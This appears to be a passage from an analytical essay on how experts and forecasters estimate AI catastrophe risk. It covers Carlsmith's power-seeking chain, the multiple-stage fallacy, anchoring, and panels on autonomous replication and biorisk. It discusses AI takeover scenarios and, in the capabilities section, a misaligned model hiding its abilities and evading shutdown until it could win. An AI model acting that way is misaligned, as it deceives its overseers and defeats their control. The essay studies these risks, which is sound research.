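The noise model may not apply to AI experts in this simple form. In the model, the average estimate can't fall below d, yet the median skeptic in the adversarial collaboration put the catastrophe at 0.1%. The students' answers implied a d of about 0.235, more than ten times the value in the table. Experts also have no AI catastrophes to remember, so one who answers 0.1% has probably worked it out some other way, perhaps from a base rate.

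### Hedging from a small sample

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, explain the same distortions without assuming that people misread anything. In their account, people imagine cases as well as remembering them, and hedge because they can only imagine a few. A person who imagines N futures, S of which contain the outcome, reports

(S + β) / (N + 2β)

where β reflects what she expected before imagining any of them. With β = 1, someone who imagines 48 futures and finds no catastrophe in them answers 1/50, or 2%. This is sensible, since 48 safe futures don't prove that a catastrophe is impossible. Her average estimate follows the same formula as in the noise model, with d = β/(N + 2β), which here is 0.02.

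But the theories differ on whether thinking harder would help. In the Bayesian sampler, d shrinks as the person imagines more futures, so she could answer 0.1% after imagining 998 futures without a catastrophe. In the noise model, recalling more episodes makes her answers less variable but doesn't change their average.

The noise model and the Bayesian sampler also disagree about conditional forecasts. Zhu and colleagues assume that people estimate P(U|C) the same way as any other probability, by imagining futures in which C holds. The false positives then don't cancel exactly, and the law of total probability can fail on average when two events are closely related. To test this, they asked 59 students about English weather using two pairs of near-synonyms, "icy" and "frosty" and "normal" and "typical". For each pair, they checked four identities that should average zero under the noise model.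 Seven of the eight results differed from zero, in the directions that the Bayesian sampler predicts. In another experiment, which used less closely related descriptions such as "cold" and "rainy", these checks could not distinguish the two theories.

The two models' predictions would barely differ for a rare AI catastrophe. If P(U) is 1%, P(C) is 20%, P(U|C) is 3% and d is 0.02, the branches combine to 2.96% under the noise model and 2.99% under the Bayesian sampler.

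### Asking again in different words

Zhu and colleagues had each student answer every question three times and used the averages, which were still incoherent. Both theories allow for this, because averaging removes only the scatter. Someone whose noise-free estimate is 1% and whose d is 0.02 would still average about 2.96% after a thousand answers, and their averages for the conjunctions would sum to about 4.96%.

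Repeating the questions can still help show whether a forecaster's incoherence comes from random noise or systematic error. For example, the concerned expert's branches combined to almost nine points more than her P(U). If rewording the questions twice produced gaps of eight and ten points, her average gap would still be about nine, which would suggest systematic error. Gaps of −10 and +1 would instead bring the average to about zero, which would suggest random noise.

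In *Latent Coherence* (October 2026), Potash applied this method to the law of total probability. The subjects were seven language models, not human experts, and the questions were unrelated to AI risk. In one item, the model receives several sources' reports on whether a textile plant will close, along with how often each source has been right before. It must estimate the probability that the plant closes, the probability that a certain newspaper is careful, and the probabilities of closure if the newspaper is careful and if it is careless. The correct answers, in order, are 30.7%, 25.8%, 11.4% and 37.4%, and the last three combine to give the first. Potash asked each question separately so that no answer could influence another.

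Potash measured the gap between the direct answer and the combined branches in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). On this scale, a move from 1% to 2% is about as large as a move from 33% to 50%. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The mean gap across 90 items ranged from 0.08 to 0.37.

For 57 items, Potash asked the questions in three wordings, such as "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". The variation between wordings shows how noisy the answers are. Averaging over three wordings leaves a third of the noise variance, so Potash subtracted that third from the mean squared average gap and took the square root. The result is the persistent gap, the part that rewording does not remove.

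| Language model | Mean gap | Rewording noise | Persistent gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) |
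| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) |

The persistent gap can be larger than the mean gap because it gives extra weight to a few big errors and comes from fewer items. Gemini and GLM have the same mean gap, but GLM's gaps mostly scatter around zero, so averaging would remove much of its incoherence, while most of Gemini's would remain. No simple correction would fix the persistent errors either, because they varied from item to item, and Gemini's direct answers tended to be too low relative to its branches while Haiku's tended to be too high.

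Larger gaps went with larger errors in the direct answer, with a rank correlation between 0.40 and 0.62 within each language model. This is partly arithmetic, since two numbers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The size of the gap also doesn't show which number is more accurate. Among the items with the largest gaps, the combined branches were closer to the truth than the direct answer 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku.

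Potash excluded items whose true probabilities were below 10% or above 90%, so the results say little about rare outcomes, even for language models.

### When to average and when to change the question

Researchers can reduce gaps that scatter around zero by averaging repeated answers, but if a gap persists, they have to change the question. Representativeness, unpacking and confusion of the inverse tend to produce persistent gaps, because a person who makes one of these mistakes is likely to make it again.

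Small changes to how a question is asked can make incoherent answers much less common. Tversky and Kahneman asked students without statistical training what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one. 65% of the students made the error of giving a higher answer to the second question. The error rate fell to 31% when Tversky and Kahneman also asked for the percentage who were over 55, to 25% when they asked how many of 100 men fitted each description instead of what percentage, and to 11% when they made both changes.

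The bias in the noise model comes from random error, but addressing it also requires asking different questions. Researchers could ask for P(C), P(U|C) and P(U|not-C) instead of the two conjunctions, since the false positives should then roughly cancel when the answers are combined. The combined estimate would agree with the direct estimate of P(U), but both would still be too high for a rare outcome.

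The data from the AI risk panels described so far are not enough to choose between these remedies. The adversarial collaboration's archive has no repeated answers, and McCaslin and colleagues' follow-up came months later in a different format. It is unclear whether any other AI risk panel has asked the same questions in several wordings within a short period.

Doing so would be harder with experts than with language models. An expert who has spent an hour on the probability of extinction will remember her number and may repeat it, which would make her look less noisy than she is. But even a rough measure of noise would help researchers decide how large a mismatch to treat as an error. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, included the law of total probability among ten tests and allowed small violations in all of them. They point out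 that an election model that gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next is not worthless.

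## Chains of conditional probabilities and the direct estimate

An expert who finds it hard to put a number on an AI catastrophe can instead list the steps that lead to one, judge how likely each step is supposing that all the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. For three steps A, B and C, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

The chain rule of probability is exact, so a coherent expert would get the same answer by multiplying the conditional probabilities as by estimating the overall probability directly. A real expert's two answers can differ several-fold, and people who work on AI risk disagree about which to trust.

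### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) set out a chain of premises to which dozens of people have since assigned their own probabilities. The premises concern what he calls APS systems, which are AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These systems also make plans in pursuit of objectives and can work out what they would gain from having power over people. Each premise is about what happens by 2070 and assumes that the earlier premises are true.

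| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
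| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5% and called it unstable. Using his lowest and highest plausible values for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%, and even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall figure to above 10%, without giving new probabilities for the premises. Raising the probability of each of the first five premises by just 15% of its value (from 65% to about 75%, for instance, or from 40% to 46%) lifts the product to 10.3%.

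Small errors compound in the same way. If an expert understates each of six steps by a tenth of its true value, the product is 0.9⁶, or 53%, of what it should be. Errors in both directions mostly cancel. If three steps are a tenth too low and three are a tenth too high, the product is only 3% too low. The size of the error therefore depends mainly on whether some bias shifts all the steps in the same direction.

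Carlsmith gives three reasons why multiplying probabilities along a chain of premises might produce too low an estimate. People may find it hard to imagine how much they would change their minds if the earlier premises turned out to be true. They may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each added premise lowers the estimate. And the conclusion may be true even if a premise is false. He also warns that a short argument or a direct forecast can make it easy to overlook how many things have to go wrong.

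As a check, he merged the six premises into three and assigned them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. These multiply to 4.6%, close to his original estimate. He did not expect this to remove much bias, because he had tried to keep his probabilities consistent across the two versions and was already used to thinking in six steps.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named the objection in 2016. His example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican presidential nomination, gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each, and put his chance of winning the nomination at about 2%. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had cleared four of the six hurdles. Silver's estimates implied a 25% chance of clearing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

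When an event forecast at 2% happens, that alone does little to discredit the forecast. The gap between 25% and 74% is stronger evidence against it because it concerns the conditional probabilities, although the markets also had months of news that Silver lacked. Yudkowsky argued that Silver had pictured the later hurdles as they looked in August, instead of asking what he would believe about Trump after watching him win four times.

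He added that the correct conditional numbers can sound reckless. To match the markets, someone would have had to put the last two hurdles at about 90% and 80%, and people who have read about overconfidence are reluctant to give such high figures. An author who wants a low answer can exploit this reluctance by listing more stages.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares suspected that the multi-step format had produced Carlsmith's 5% estimate. He argued that someone trying to look reasonably uncertain will put every step near 50%. That gives about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, whatever the subject, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two.

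Soares then tried both versions on himself. His off-the-cuff numbers came to 77% with three premises and 69% with six. He had put strong incentives at 100%, so the two chains should have agreed almost exactly. Half of the difference arose because he assigned 95% in one version and 90% in the other to essentially the same premise about the difficulty of alignment. The rest came from splitting one 95% step into two 95% steps. Soares was only one person and was looking for the effect, but it did appear even though he knew about it.

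There is little evidence that this mistake is common. Yudkowsky had also cited Jeff Kaufman's breakdown of the odds that cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them) will work as an egregious case. Kaufman replied that all his probabilities were conditional on the earlier steps, and that he wanted to see more examples of how the method performs before anyone called it a fallacy. A commenter who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters routinely multiplied the probabilities of steps.

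### Conditioning on the earlier steps

Suppose an expert thinks AI alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each of two steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. She correctly gives the first step 50%. If she also gives the second step 50%, because that is its probability given what she knows today, she gets 25% when she multiplies the two.

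But the first step would be evidence. Having seen it happen, she should be 90% sure that alignment is hard, which makes the second step's probability

0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%

and the product 41%. Her mistake shows up only if she also gives a direct estimate, or explains her reasoning.

Soares and Carlsmith disagreed over premise 5, the step from a trillion dollars of damage to the disempowerment of humanity. Carlsmith thought the two were far apart and gave the step 40%. Soares gave it 95%, because he thought few AI systems would be capable enough to do the damage but not capable enough to disempower humanity. Carlsmith was sympathetic, and said he had been thinking about revising his number to reflect a closer link between the damage and disempowerment.

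He did not accept that all the premises in the chain are correlated. He thinks the ease of alignment is largely unrelated to when APS systems arrive or how well governments respond. Where an underlying factor does connect several premises, he would add that factor as a premise. In the invented example, the chain would start with whether alignment is hard, and the next two steps would be independent.

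### Routes that skip a step

A catastrophe can also happen when a premise is false. Carlsmith acknowledges this and calls the product of his probabilities a lower bound. Someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or deploy one by accident. He adds another percentage point or two for such cases.

The law of total probability gives the risk added by futures that reach catastrophe without one of the chain's steps. By Carlsmith's numbers, APS systems are feasible but strong incentives are missing in 65% × 20%, or 13%, of futures. If 5% of those futures ended in catastrophe anyway (an invented figure), they would add 0.65 percentage points to the total. About 40% of them would have to end in catastrophe to double his estimate. Carlsmith told Soares that he doubted the missing routes accounted for anything close to half of the risk, since nearly every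 AI takeover scenario includes his last three premises.

Soares's deeper objection was about which outcome, catastrophe or survival, should require several conditions to hold together. Carlsmith had restated his argument in positive terms, as a list of ways humanity might escape, and got a 95% chance of escaping. But in that version any one escape is enough, so giving each of six premises a 50% chance puts survival at 63 in 64. Soares instead proposed a chain of conditions for survival. Humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a competent research culture. Someone who gave these 50%, 75% and 60% would put the chance of survival at 22.5%.

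Carlsmith answered that Soares's figure assumes humanity needs all three conditions to survive, and that nobody should be certain of that. If humanity had even a 30% chance of surviving without all three, the total would be 22.5% + 77.5% × 30%, or about 46%. Soares's chain leaves out routes to the outcome that skip a step, which is the same flaw critics find in Carlsmith's own chain.

### When a vivid chain feels too likely

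One reason to split a scenario into steps is that people also make the opposite mistake of giving a detailed scenario too high a probability, as the analysts in Istanbul did when the question supplied a plausible cause. An expert who reads a detailed account of an AI takeover and then gives one number for it may make the same mistake, and multiplying the probabilities of the steps would correct it. Carlsmith's example of a claim that needs splitting is that you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. He had a similar worry about his own argument, which struck him as "a very specific way things could go."

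There is no standard correction for this. Costello and Watts (2017) report in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* that people commit the conjunction fallacy at least 80% of the time for some events and very rarely for others, but the experiments behind those figures did not study AI experts. According to the reference entry *multiple stage fallacy*, knowing about the conjunction fallacy can also make people too ready to trust a low product. Writing out the steps may inflate a later direct estimate through the unpacking effect described earlier.

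So neither method is safe by default. The useful question is whether people who use both get different answers.

### What the reviewers answered

Open Philanthropy, the funder where Carlsmith worked, gave the forecasting company Good Judgment a $231,000 contract to have superforecasters review his report. Twenty-one of them, each working alone, estimated the probabilities of the six premises and the overall risk in September 2022. They then compared views on a shared platform, where others joined them, and the group gave its final forecasts in May 2023.

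| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Soares | Superforecasters' median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| 4. Damage over $1 trillion | 65% | 95% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity disempowered | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 69% | 0.2% |
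| Overall figure | 5%, later above 10% | above 77% | 1% |

The product of the superforecasters' probabilities for the first three premises was twice Carlsmith's, but their product for the last three was about a fiftieth of his. Carlsmith thought their 40% on the final premise largely reflected a philosophical disagreement about what counts as a catastrophe.

Their median overall estimate is about five times the product of their medians for the individual steps. This gap could reflect the multiple-stage fallacy, but it could also come from using group medians, which can mislead here just as they can with the law of total probability. The individual forecasts from September 2022 allow a better test. Four of the 21 people left gaps, gave a range, or gave two sets of numbers. Of the other 17, 13 gave an overall figure equal or very close to the product of their own six answers, allowing for rounding.

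Such close agreement suggests that most of them multiplied and wrote down the result. If so, there is no separate direct estimate to compare with the chain. The four who departed from the product were:

| Forecaster | Product of the six answers | Overall figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% |

Three of the four gave direct estimates higher than the product of their answers, but the two largest gaps probably arose because the forecasters ignored the instruction to assume the earlier premises were true, and gave unconditional forecasts for the late ones. Expert 9 put premise 6 at 10% and the whole chain at 15%, though a product of probabilities can't exceed its smallest factor. Expert 4 gave 7%, 5% and 6% for the last three premises and 5% overall. Multiplying their answers would understate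 Expert 9's view by a factor of 37 and Expert 4's by a factor of about 700.

Open Philanthropy also collected reviews from AI researchers, philosophers and others, whose overall figures ran from 0.00002% to Soares's figure of at least 77%. Nine of these reviewers gave probabilities for all six premises, and eight of the nine gave an overall figure close to the product of those probabilities. The exception was Daniel Kokotajlo, whose probabilities multiply to 44% but whose overall figure was 65%. Kokotajlo and Soares, the two reviewers who most distrusted the method, had both raised the multiple-stage objection, and both overrode the method in their overall figures.

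Good Judgment's survey asked each superforecaster whether the product differed from the number they would have given directly, and in which direction, but the public table of forecasts doesn't include the replies. A separate pair of questions comes closer to a direct estimate. The superforecasters' medians were a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance that losing control of it would end humanity or drastically curtail its future by 2200. Those multiply to 2.4%, more than ten times the six-step product. Part of the difference must come from the extra 130 years, and AGI isn't defined the same way as an APS system.

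### Froolow's low-risk worlds

A 2022 analysis by Froolow, a health economist, used a chain like Carlsmith's to reach a much lower headline figure, 1.6%. Froolow dropped the 2070 deadline and surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. But the respondents' own answers put the risk at very roughly 10% to 50%. Multiplying their probabilities for each step gave broadly the same result as their direct estimates.

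The drop came from treating the probability of each step as uncertain. Froolow drew a value for each step from the spread of survey answers, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. A single low value is enough to make the product low, so more than half of the simulated risks were below 3%. Froolow concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world.

A commenter objected that the respondents' own conditional answers imply a much higher risk. Either most respondents were wrong about the steps, or the risk was well above 1.6%. Froolow chose the first explanation, arguing that the respondents had given single numbers and ignored their uncertainty about them.

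The dispute is about how to summarize the simulated risks. Suppose a chain has two steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the other. The four equally likely products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their arithmetic mean is 25%, the same as averaging each step to 50% and multiplying. The commenter understood Froolow to be using the geometric mean of odds instead. Converting each risk p to odds, p/(1−p), taking the fourth root of the product of the four odds, and converting back to a probability gives 12.5%, half the arithmetic mean.

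The law of total probability determines how one person's uncertainty about the steps affects her probability of catastrophe. If she thinks the four cases are equally likely, her probability is their arithmetic mean, which is 25%. Being unsure about the steps doesn't lower it. Most of her cases are mild, as Froolow says, but the 81% case supplies four fifths of the risk. A geometric mean can make sense for merging different people's opinions, which is a different task from working out what a single uncertain person should believe.

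Drawing each step separately also assumes that the steps are independent. In the earlier example, where hard alignment made both steps likely, the products are 1% or 81% and the mean is 41%. The simulation would have combined the steps' values at random, regardless of this link, and produced an estimate of 25% at most. Froolow's finding about the shape of the uncertainty is more durable. An average risk can match the risk in hardly any of the worlds that someone considers possible, so it is worth finding out which kind of world we are in.

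### A test against outcomes

None of this shows which method gives more accurate forecasts, because nobody can score a forecast of extinction. *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability* (Wright, Saunders and Ayton, 1988) compared the methods on scorable real-world forecasts. Its 36 subjects estimated the probabilities of compound events directly, and also gave the unconditional and conditional probabilities from which the researchers could calculate, or *recompose*, forecasts of the same events.

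The recomposed forecasts were no better calibrated than the direct ones, meaning that events given a 70% chance, for example, did not happen any closer to 70% of the time. They also had no better resolution, which is the ability to give different probabilities to events that happen and events that don't. When the subjects forecast compound events directly, they did about as well as they did on simple events, which weakens the usual reason for splitting a question up.

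Wright and colleagues found a weaker link between forecasters' coherence and their accuracy than they had expected. But their subjects were untrained and faced nothing like a six-step chain ending in an unprecedented event. The result counts against preferring Carlsmith's estimate to a direct one merely because it multiplies conditional probabilities, but it doesn't support the claim that multiplying makes forecasts worse.

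## Anchoring on the unconditional answer

An expert on an AI risk panel usually gives the unconditional probability P(U) first, then the conditional probability P(U|C). If she stays closer to her first number than her beliefs about the condition justify, she is anchoring on her unconditional answer. Many forecasts in the adversarial collaboration did not move from P(U) at all. Anchoring could explain this, but so could conditions that have little to do with the risk.

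### Anchoring and conservatism in the laboratory

In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman reported an experiment with a wheel of fortune that they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Their subjects said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below that number, then estimated it. The median estimate was 25% among subjects who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people start from the number in front of them and adjust too little.

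An expert's P(U) is a far better starting point than a number on a wheel, because it reflects what she believes about the risk. Her P(U|C) should often be close to it. She makes a mistake if her P(U|C) is closer to P(U) than it would have been if she had thought about the futures containing C without having just written down P(U).

The psychologist Ward Edwards studied a related error, *conservatism*, in which people revise their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough. In his best-known example, one bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue ones, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. Someone picks a bag at random, draws 12 chips from it, replacing each one, and gets eight red and four blue. Most people put the chance that this is the mostly red bag at 70% to 80%. The correct answer is 97%, because the odds start even, each red chip multiplies them by 7/3, and each blue chip divides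 them by 7/3, which leaves odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1.

Anchoring and conservatism both leave P(U|C) too close to P(U), but they have different causes. Anchoring depends on a number that the expert has stated or seen, so it should disappear if nobody asks her for P(U) beforehand. Conservatism comes from underestimating the strength of the evidence, so it would remain.

Experts may instead move too far from their unconditional answers, because people give too much weight to vivid, recent or memorable evidence, and an AI model that copies itself and evades shutdown is vivid. The laboratory results therefore don't establish which way AI experts err.

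### Why coherence checks miss it

Suppose that q is the conditional forecast an expert's beliefs support, and that she moves only a fraction k of the way to it from P(U). She will answer

P(U|C) = P(U) + k × (q − P(U))

The coherent expert in the first worked example has a P(U) of 10%, a P(C) of 20% and a P(U|C) of 30%. If she moves only halfway from P(U) to P(U|C), she says 20%, and her implied complement rises from 5% to 7.5%. Both branches are now half as far from P(U) as they should be. They still combine to 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 7.5% = 10%, so even researchers who asked for both branches would find no incoherence, provided that she anchored equally on each.

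This is true in general because the answers that pass the check form an unbroken range. That range includes P(U) and any coherent q, so it also includes every answer between them.

Anchoring can also hide incoherence. If the same expert was inclined to say 60%, her answer would exceed her ceiling of 50%. But if she starts from her unconditional answer of 10% and moves only halfway to 60%, she says 35%, which passes. Anchoring could therefore partly explain a low violation rate, like the 2% in the adversarial collaboration.

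Anchoring would also make conditions look less informative than they are. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate their value-of-information measure with an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who gives the catastrophe a probability of 20%, the condition 35%, and the catastrophe given the condition 28%, for a score of 0.0045. If 28% were her considered view but she moved only halfway there from 20% and answered 24%, the score would drop to about 0.0011. Halving the update removes roughly three quarters of the score because the score grows approximately with the square of the update. If the participants anchored, this could partly account for the finding that events before 2030 explain little of the disagreement about AI risk.

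### Forecasts about dangerous capabilities

In the 2023 collaboration, the condition that most narrowed the expected disagreement involved ARC Evals, an organization that tests AI models and is now called METR. Participants supposed that by the end of 2030, ARC Evals or a similar project would conclude that the best models could work out how to replicate autonomously, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". All 22 participants answered, and the median update was from 0.1% to 0.25% among skeptics and from 22.9% to 30.5% among the concerned, according to Rosenberg and colleagues' detailed analysis.

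These medians are uncertain because the same report elsewhere gives the median P(U|C) for this question as 1% among skeptics and 25% among the concerned, without explaining the difference. The skeptics expected their risk estimate to rise two and a half times according to one set of medians and tenfold according to the other. The figures of 22.9% and 30.5% also exactly match the answers of one concerned participant (alias Yael), so they may be the answers of a person in the middle of the group rather than medians calculated separately.

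Nine people expected a large update. Estimates would rise to 5% for two skeptics and by 5 to 20 percentage points for five concerned participants. The other two, both concerned, would become *less* worried, one falling from 25% to 17% and the other from 60% to 3%. The table gives five participants' answers, under their aliases, with the implied complement.

| Participant | P(C) | P(U) | P(U\|C) | Implied P(U\|not-C) |
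|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, skeptic | 0.1% | 0.02% | 5% | 0.015% |
| Gus, skeptic | 3.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 0.34% |
| Blake, skeptic | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael, concerned | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Ume, concerned | 6% | 60% | 3% | 63.6% |

Kim feared that a single mistake or a "grumpy human" could release a self-replicating AI that nobody could detect or hunt down. Kim still thought extinction would be unlikely, because other AI systems would help defend people. Gus thought the finding would show that developers were building networks that were hard to control and on their way to acting independently, even if the networks weren't especially capable in other ways.

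Ume's drop to 3% follows from an argument, although it looks like a mistake. A model able to do all this could also choose whether to reveal it. An aligned model would demonstrate its abilities harmlessly when asked. For a misaligned model to reveal them, it would have to be clever enough to evade shutdown but foolish enough to reveal this before it could win. Ume thought that combination unlikely, and also doubted that anyone would run such a dangerous test in an open environment. A positive result would therefore mostly be good news about alignment. Other concerned participants thought that a positive result might prompt governments to act, or would at least show that evaluations worked.

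Xander, a concerned participant, described a method that closely resembles anchoring and adjustment: "Baseline p(x-risk) of 35%, plus 10% for shorter timelines." Starting from P(U) and adding something for the news is a reasonable way to forecast, and nothing in Xander's answer shows that ten points was too little. But anyone who forecasts this way risks anchoring bias, because they may adjust too little.

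### Other explanations for small updates

Thirteen of the 22 expected smaller updates, and two of those, both skeptics, expected none. One innocent explanation would be that they already expected the evaluators to find these capabilities. The law of total probability shows how much that could matter:

P(U|C) − P(U) = P(not-C) × (P(U|C) − P(U|not-C))

The more likely someone thinks condition C is, the less learning that C is true should change their forecast. For someone who puts C at 90%, the update is only a tenth of the gap between their forecasts with and without C. But the median skeptic put the finding at 1%, which makes the update 99% of the gap, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%, which makes it 75%. Few of the people who didn't update can have done so because they already expected the finding.

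The condition may also have given them little new information. James, a skeptic, pointed out that a model might have all three abilities "only barely", that it need not harm anyone, and that the result would probably lead people to strengthen safeguards. Blake thought the question was less about misalignment than about whether evaluators could pressure a model into suspicious behaviour under artificial conditions. That view explains Blake's move from 0.20% to 0.22% without assuming any anchoring, though Blake may also have come up with it to justify a number already chosen.

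Bayes' rule offers a way to test such an answer, because P(U|C) implies a value for P(C|U). A skeptic who answers 0.1% for the catastrophe, 1% for the finding and 0.25% for the catastrophe given the finding implies that P(C|U) is

0.01 × 0.0025 / 0.001 = 2.5%

So if AI destroys civilization by 2100, there is only a 2.5% chance that evaluators will have found these abilities by 2030. A skeptic might well accept that, because the median skeptic did not expect AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future until 2450, and any catastrophe this century could easily begin long after 2030. But if she decided on reflection that 10% was more plausible, her P(U|C) should have been 1%. The two published medians for the skeptics differ by exactly this much. The 2023 answers can't settle this, because nobody asked for P(C|U).

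Among the concerned, opposite updates clearly cancelled out in some medians. Another condition was that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Given that growth, six of the 11 concerned participants would lower their forecasts and five would raise them. Every one of them found this question more informative than any skeptic did. Their median P(U|C) was 26%, barely above their initial median of 25%, which on its own would look like heavy anchoring. Vincent gave the catastrophe a 60% chance with such growth and an implied 13.9% without it, because economically useful AI and dangerous AI seemed likely to have much in common. Stella gave 1% with the growth and an implied 19.8% without it, because the question counted only growth from AI that humans controlled.

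Opposite effects can also cancel within one person's judgment. Riley thought that a finding of autonomous replication would make an adequate policy response more likely but leave less time to prepare, and didn't know "how it all washes out". An expert who weighs two such effects and ends up near P(U) gives the same answer as one who anchors on P(U).

The concerned participants' median also moved well away from 25% on other questions. It fell to 2% if most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed that a theoretical solution should work, and rose to 40% if major powers went to war for at least a year. These shifts don't rule out anchoring, because a person who should have moved to 1% but stopped at 2% would still have anchored a little.

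If anchored people need effort to adjust, more thinking time should take them further from P(U). The collaboration happened to include a rough test of this, because participants answered nearly the same evaluation question twice, first for about ten minutes and then for about an hour. The skeptics' median P(U|C) was 0.25% in the quick version and 1% in the longer one, as anchoring would predict. But the concerned group's median rose from 20% to 25%, back to where the group had started. The detailed analysis also gives the skeptics' median in the longer version as 0.25%, and if that figure is correct, their median didn't change. The wording and probably the set of respondents also differed slightly between the two versions.

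Cancellation and mixed signals explain the concerned group's small median update better than anchoring does. Cancellation is harder to apply to the skeptics' answers, because nearly all participants thought the finding would be bad news. The main alternative to anchoring is that the skeptics considered the condition weak evidence, and the answers collected in 2023 can't rule out either explanation.

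### The biological risk study

The conditional forecasts moved much further in the study described earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. In that study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 strong generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. They then considered 13 scenarios about what LLMs could do. In one scenario, AI would match the best of five teams of virologists in the first quarter of 2026 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median expert's forecast was 0.3% without this condition and 1.5% with it. The generalists' results were similar.

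An expert can coherently multiply her risk estimate by five under a condition only if she gives that condition at most a 20% chance. Most of the experts seem to have met this requirement, since they generally forecast that the capabilities in the study would arrive between 2030 and 2040. Those forecasts also mean that they could not have discounted the virology result as something they already expected.

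Stating 0.3% first did not stop the experts from giving a conditional forecast five times as high, but 1.5% may still have been too low. Without a group that gave the conditional forecast before stating a baseline, researchers can't tell whether the same experts would otherwise have said 1%, 3% or 10%.

The condition soon came true. The Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organization SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that, as of April 2025, it matched a top-performing team of virologists. Most participants had not expected this until after 2030. The institute thought models had probably also met another condition, strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats.

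This gave the researchers an unusual chance to re-survey the same people and see whether their forecasts had risen to 1.5%. The institute's published summaries don't report that they did so.

### Predicted and actual updates

Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters about the Active Site trial after August 2025, months after o3 had reached the virology threshold. Their 77 respondents gave a median probability of 0.3% for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. If the earlier conditional forecasts had correctly predicted how experts would react to the virology result, a similar panel should have answered closer to 1.5%. This indirect comparison suggests that the earlier experts overestimated how much the result would change their minds, which is the opposite of anchoring.

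The comparison is loose because these were different people, and 30 of the 77 were superforecasters. Some may not have heard about the virology result, and those who had could reasonably have decided that the test meant less than they once thought. The trial's report, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), notes that little research exists on whether strong benchmark scores translate into help for people in physical laboratories.

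Parry and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison, because they asked people for conditional forecasts before the trial's results were known and surveyed 65 of them again three months later. When forecasters were asked to suppose that only 5% of participants succeeded at the core tasks, their median forecast of the outbreak risk was 0.3%, the same as the unconditional median. The LLM group's actual success rate was 5.2%, and the median forecast after learning this was 0.2%.

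Anchoring could explain that pattern. Forecasters had expected 27% of the LLM group to succeed, so a rate of 5% should have been good news, yet the median conditional forecast did not fall until that result was real rather than hypothetical. But the difference is only a tenth of a percentage point, and the first survey's median is given as 0.3% in the text and 0.2% in a footnote about a chart, apparently because the two figures cover different respondents. By the second survey, the forecasters had also seen one another's predictions, and three months of other news had passed.

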